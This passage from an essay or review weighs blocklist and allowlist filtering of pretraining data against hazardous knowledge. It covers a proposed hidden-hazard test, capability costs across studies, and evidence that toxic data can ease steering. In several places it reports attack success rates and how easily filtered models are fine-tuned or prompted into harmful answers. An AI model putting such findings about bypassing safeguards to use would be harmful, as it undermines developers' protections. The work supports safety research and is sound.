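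A developer can extend a blocklist further by lowering the threshold at which a classifier flags text. Rathi and Radford tested filters that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. A medical filter that removes half of all tokens must take out much text only loosely related to medicine, and could easily catch a hazard in a neighbouring subject. The researchers measured the effect on medicine and on subjects they wanted to keep, so their results do not show how many unlisted hazards such a filter would catch.

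However, even a very broad blocklist works only for hazards that resemble something on it. A biology filter would not have removed the Log4j documentation at any reasonable threshold. How the two kinds of list compare depends on what the unforeseen hazard looks like:

| The unforeseen hazard resembles | Broad blocklist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| A blocked subject only | Mostly excludes it | Excludes it |
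| An approved subject only | Admits it | Mostly admits it |
| Both | Depends on the threshold | Depends on how strictly the developer approves text |
| Neither | Admits it | Excludes it |

The allowlist has a large advantage only when the hazard resembles neither kind of subject. The two sides differ mainly on how often that happens. People who expect new dangers to come mostly from virology, chemistry and computer security have good reason to prefer a broad blocklist for those fields, while people who expect them from unfamiliar subjects have more reason to want an allowlist. The Log4j case fits neither expectation well, since the hazard was in ordinary software documentation, which many developers would want to keep.

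### Testing coverage with a hidden hazard

Nobody can test a list against a hazard that nobody knows about, but researchers can simulate one by hiding a subject from the people who write the lists.

The organisers would choose several harmless subjects and treat them as hazards. They would tell two teams about one subject, such as medicine, and explain what the model is for. One team would write a blocklist and the other an allowlist. The organisers would keep the other subjects secret until both teams had fixed their lists and thresholds.

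For a school model, the hidden subjects could include veterinary medicine, which is close to the blocked subject, and the chemistry of photography, which might appear in approved science textbooks. They could also include beekeeping, whose manuals would probably resemble neither the blocked subject nor the approved textbooks. Testing only subjects like beekeeping would overstate how well the allowlist works, and testing only subjects like veterinary medicine would overstate how well the blocklist works.

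The easiest thing to measure is the share of documents on each hidden subject that gets past each list. This does not require training a model, and it would replace the invented percentages in the worked example with real ones. The organisers could then train models on the filtered collections and test them on the hidden subjects.

To separate leaks from inference, the organisers could train another model on the allowlisted text after removing every passage on the hidden subjects. If that model still answered questions about beekeeping better than its general ability would predict, it must have inferred the answers from approved material. The organisers would need fairly large models, because small ones combine facts badly.

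Testing an allowlist on one hidden subject would prove little. Even if it kept out ten randomly chosen subjects, the organisers could be 95% confident only that it would fail on fewer than about 26% of such subjects, because a list with a 26% failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of keeping out all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The organisers could run a larger test by hiding one topic at a time from Wikipedia's 64-topic classification, which Shilov and colleagues used for their filters. Because the teams would know that something was hidden, they might make their lists stricter than usual, so the organisers should record how much harmless text each list removes.

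The organisers would still have to think of every hidden subject themselves, and an unforeseen hazard might be stranger than anything they chose. A historical test would avoid this problem. Researchers could have lists drawn up using only what people knew before a certain date, then check how the lists treat software documentation that later turned out to describe a serious flaw. People can't reliably forget flaws they have since read about, but a language model trained only on text from before that date might be able to write the lists instead, provided that no later text had leaked into its training data.

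## What each approach costs in useful ability

The main argument against allowlists is that they remove too much useful ability along with the hazards. Blocklists have costs too. A developer who uses either kind of list can pay in four ways:

- The model loses harmless knowledge close to the hazard, such as vaccine research when the target is dangerous virology.
- The model gets worse in general, even at subjects that have nothing to do with the hazard.
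- The developer has less control over the model's behaviour, because a model that has never seen harmful text may be harder to train to avoid it.
- Labelling data and retraining models costs money.

A model probably loses more knowledge and general ability with an allowlist than with a blocklist, because an allowlist leaves out everything nobody has judged. The size of the difference is uncertain, since researchers have mostly measured blocklists.

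### What the studies measured

| Study | Method | Model | Useful ability afterwards | Extra compute or labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Strong document filter (blocklist) | 6.9 billion parameters | Average of four general tests fell from 56.1% to 55.5% | At most 0.83% more training compute |
| Rathi and Radford | Token removal (blocklist) | 1.8 billion parameters | Slightly worse at biology, no noticeable loss in other subjects | A small fraction of training compute |
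| Li, Pan and colleagues | RMU (blocklist) | Mixtral-8x7B | MMLU fell from 68.2% to 67.1% | Further training of three layers |
| Shilov and colleagues | Removable parameters (blocklist) | Trained on Wikipedia | Same general performance as ordinary training | 5% to 6% more training compute |
| Lee and colleagues | UNDO (blocklist) | Gemma-2-2B | MMLU 4.88% lower | Distillation on 300 million tokens |
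| Lee, Han and Yun | Token Inoculation (blocklist) | Qwen2.5-14B | General score fell from 79.7% to 74.2% | Further training on biology papers and 2,000 questions |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Probe and classifier on conversations (blocklist) | Claude models | 0.05% of real queries refused | About 1% more running cost |
| Kandpal and colleagues | Openly licensed text (allowlist) | 1.7 billion parameters | Worse than web text on most tests, better on MMLU and school science | Hand checks of 1,000 websites |
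| Yunis and colleagues | Fine-tuning for approved tasks (allowlist) | 7 or 8 billion parameters | 1% of approved requests refused | A few thousand examples or fewer |

Nobody can rank the methods from these figures, because the models, subjects and tests all differ. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so losing a point also removes a larger share of a weak model's lead over guessing. The strong document filter lowered the model's score from 44.9% to 43.2%, removing about 9% of its lead. Mixtral lost about 2.5% of its lead after RMU.

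A general test can also hide a severe loss in subjects close to the dangerous knowledge. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including virology. If every subject counts equally, a model whose virology score fell from 60% to 25% would lose only about 0.6 points overall (35 ÷ 57). RMU caused this kind of loss in introductory virology and computer security.

How much compute filtering takes relative to training depends on the measure. The 0.83% for document filtering counts arithmetic operations. About two-thirds of those were used by language models to label and rewrite examples for the classifier, which a developer could reuse for the next model. But O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtering run occupied 80 processors for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 to train one model. Filtering therefore took nearly a fifth as much processor time as training.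 This share is probably so much higher than 0.83% because the processors were idle for much of the run.

Applying an allowlist need not cost more than applying a blocklist, because a classifier can score text as approved as easily as it can score text as hazardous. If too little text passes, the developer has to find or write more, which costs more than the filtering.

Distillation into a fresh model takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and Lee and colleagues point out that applying unlearning to the large model first would add little compute.

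### Why an allowlist may cost more than the missing facts

Text that looks irrelevant to a skill may help a model learn it. *On the creation of narrow AI* demonstrates this with the artificial task it also uses to study pruning. In that task, a network reports whether certain digits contain an odd or even number of ones.

In this version, the input contained 64 digits that might matter. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether a different group of four digits contained an odd or even number of ones. In one composite task, it had to do the same for all 16 of those digits together. Suppose the four groups are 1011, 0000, 1100 and 0111. They contain three, zero, two and three ones, so the simple answers are odd, even, even and odd. The total is eight, so the composite answer is even. A network that has solved the simple tasks can get the composite answer by counting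 the odd groups. Here there are two, so the total number of ones is even.

Michaud and his colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks in equal proportion, and 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks they trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

The composite task is very hard to learn directly. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has found 15 of the 16 right digits still does no better than guessing, so training provides almost no signal that it is close. The researchers think the networks worked out the simple answers in their first layer and combined them in the second. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. Even these did better than networks trained on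 the composite task alone, so broad training seems to help in another way too.

A developer who wanted only the composite skill, and approved only examples of it, would have ended up with a network that lacked that skill. A blocklist that named one of the simple tasks could cause the same failure, but an allowlist is more likely to, because it leaves out every simple task that nobody thought to approve.

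The researchers caution that the task is "fairly contrived" and that they do not know how strong such effects are in real tasks. They note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. Partial progress is also useful in most real skills. For example, a model that knows half the grammar of a language predicts text in that language better than one that knows none.

Language model studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest a milder effect. Kandpal and colleagues' model has weak common sense, possibly because its training data included too few blogs and hobby pages. A developer of a scientific assistant might see no reason to approve such pages.

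In the SYNTH experiment, by contrast, a narrow allowlist produced a better model than all of English Wikipedia did. But larger models with broad training wrote the SYNTH exercises, so the model trained on them may have gained some of the benefits of breadth indirectly. In Michaud and his colleagues' Python experiments, a pruned general model needed less data than a model trained only on code, which is also consistent with a benefit from breadth. None of these comparisons varied only the breadth of the text, so the size of its effect in specialist language models is still unknown.

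### When harmful text makes a model easier to control

Developers often filter out toxic text, such as insults and slurs, because they expect a model trained on it to be toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering still makes sense when models get safety training later. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a clean collection of web pages, adding posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of clean text the same and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25%, training two models at each level.

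As expected, the models trained on 4chan posts were more toxic at first. The researchers then used steering, which finds a direction in a model's activations associated with toxicity and pushes the activations the other way while the model writes. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity | Loss on ordinary text |
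|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the model trained on some toxic text became less toxic than the clean model did with strong steering, and it lost much less general ability. Toxicity after steering was lowest when toxic text made up about 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's.

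The benefit of including toxic text depended on the kind of safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning left the two models with similar toxicity scores, 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the one whose training data was 10% toxic text. With direct preference optimisation, the scores were 38.86 and 27.45.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its activations, and there are usually more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They measured the overlap of concept i as

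entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a tiny model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, the concepts that were rare in the training data overlapped most with others, and the overlap fell as they became more common. If toxicity is rare in the training data, pushing a model away from it may therefore also push the model away from something useful.

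The steering result is convincing for these small models, but other findings are weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack using 200 harmful requests succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the one trained with 4chan posts, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance. Models trained with a moderate share of 4chan posts showed a small gain in general knowledge, but the larger total amount of training text might explain part of it.

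*Safety Pretraining* used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages so that they explained the harm, a compromise between keeping the pages and deleting them. One page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains that history to a child. The researchers produced about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text and added examples of refusals and moral lessons. They also put a special marker in harmful passages so that the finished model could avoid continuations likely to lead to the marker.

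Attacks on the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. Its scores on standard tests did not fall, but it refused modestly more harmless requests. These results come from filtering combined with the other measures, so they do not show how much the filtering contributed.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering more directly on two models from that project, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The two had similar general ability. Filtering provided little protection, because the filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests. It also gave the developer somewhat less control, because the filtered model was much easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of harmful answers.

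### Knowledge and propensities

This result seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering made models slow to relearn proxy biology. O'Brien and colleagues reconcile the two by distinguishing precise knowledge, which only a few documents teach, from propensities such as toxicity, which Casper would call tendencies. On this view, filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge but does little against propensities, and it may leave the model less able to recognise what it should avoid.

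Later results partly support the hypothesis. In Sam and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the base model trained only on safe text continued harmful requests most often, which is consistent with the claim about propensities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that token removal made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, as the claim about knowledge would predict.

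Other results don't fit as well. In the same experiment, document filtering made refusals much less selective, so filtering knowledge can also weaken control. In the Token Inoculation experiments, models that retained more knowledge of hazardous biology tended to refuse more selectively. Phi-1.5, trained mostly on generated textbooks, gave fewer toxic answers than two larger models trained on web text. This suggests that the choice of training text can reduce a propensity, but the comparison is loose because the models differed in many other ways.

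Rathi and Radford expect filtering to work on some propensities too. For example, they suggest that removing stories about misbehaving AI systems from the training data might make a model less likely to misbehave, but they did not test this.

We can also infer little about skills from the hypothesis. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its ability to find and exploit software flaws after Moonshot filtered its training data, probably because ordinary programming text teaches much of what this requires.

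### Who loses dual-use knowledge

People who need dual-use knowledge for their work bear most of the loss. O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of the documents that their more careful, two-stage filter removed. The sample includes a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, research on the rejection of transplanted airways, and an encyclopaedia article on combining antibiotics. A doctor could use any of these. The filter also removed an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

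The sample shows what was left out of the training data. The team's tests of harmless biology did not cover hepatitis or transplants, so it is unclear whether the model became worse at those topics. The general tests in the other studies would also miss most of this harm, because they do not include the kind of work that clinicians, vaccine researchers or security analysts do.

Filtering can also hurt people outside these professions, because a filtered model may give a wrong answer instead of "I don't know." When Rathi and Radford asked their models how adults usually get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, the unfiltered model correctly mentioned contaminated food, while one of the filtered models listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

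Search tools can restore some of the missing facts, as the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* suggests, so a vaccine researcher with a good database might notice little difference when looking up a published result. Search could help less after token removal, because the model has never seen most medical words in use. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could repeat medical words from a prompt but almost always misused them.

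A search tool also helps less with skills such as finding new flaws in software. Filtering that makes a model worse at attacking software probably makes it worse at testing a company's own software too.

Vetted access to an unfiltered model could restore both facts and skills to people who qualify. Rathi and Radford argue that this would not require training two models from scratch. Most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could train a filtered model and then add the dual-use text to a copy. They think this would be reasonably efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker.

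With an open-weight model, no one can grant access. A hospital could download a filtered model and fine-tune it on medical papers, but it would meet the same resistance as an attacker. The hospital's advantage is that it may already have good data and people who understand it.

### When the cost is small

Filtering should reduce useful ability least when the model is large, text is plentiful and the hazard is easy to separate from everything else. *Deep Ignorance* comes close to this case, since even the strong filter barely lowered general scores. O'Brien and colleagues consider better classifiers a tractable engineering problem, so the loss could shrink further. Larger models may also tolerate a stricter filter, because they learn more from each remaining document. If a missing fact matters, a trusted user can get it from a database.

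The case for strict filtering is weaker for small models. Developers can make up for the ability lost to a strict filter by training a bigger model, but not if the model must be small enough to run on a phone. They would then need a more precise classifier, or would have to accept either a weaker model or one with more hazardous knowledge.

Filtering also reduces useful ability more when text is scarce. O'Brien and colleagues had enough text to replace what they discarded by repeating a small part of the rest. An allowlist can leave far less. A developer using only FineWeb-Edu would have to go through it about 28 times to train on as many tokens as Qwen3 8B did, and models learn less from repeated text than from new text.

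Even a large model and unlimited text would not help much if the same knowledge were both hazardous and scientifically useful. Removing viral proteins from protein models did little harm to their other abilities, but a vaccine researcher needs to know about viruses. A perfect blocklist would remove knowledge that researcher needs, and an allowlist could keep it only by approving the hazardous knowledge too.
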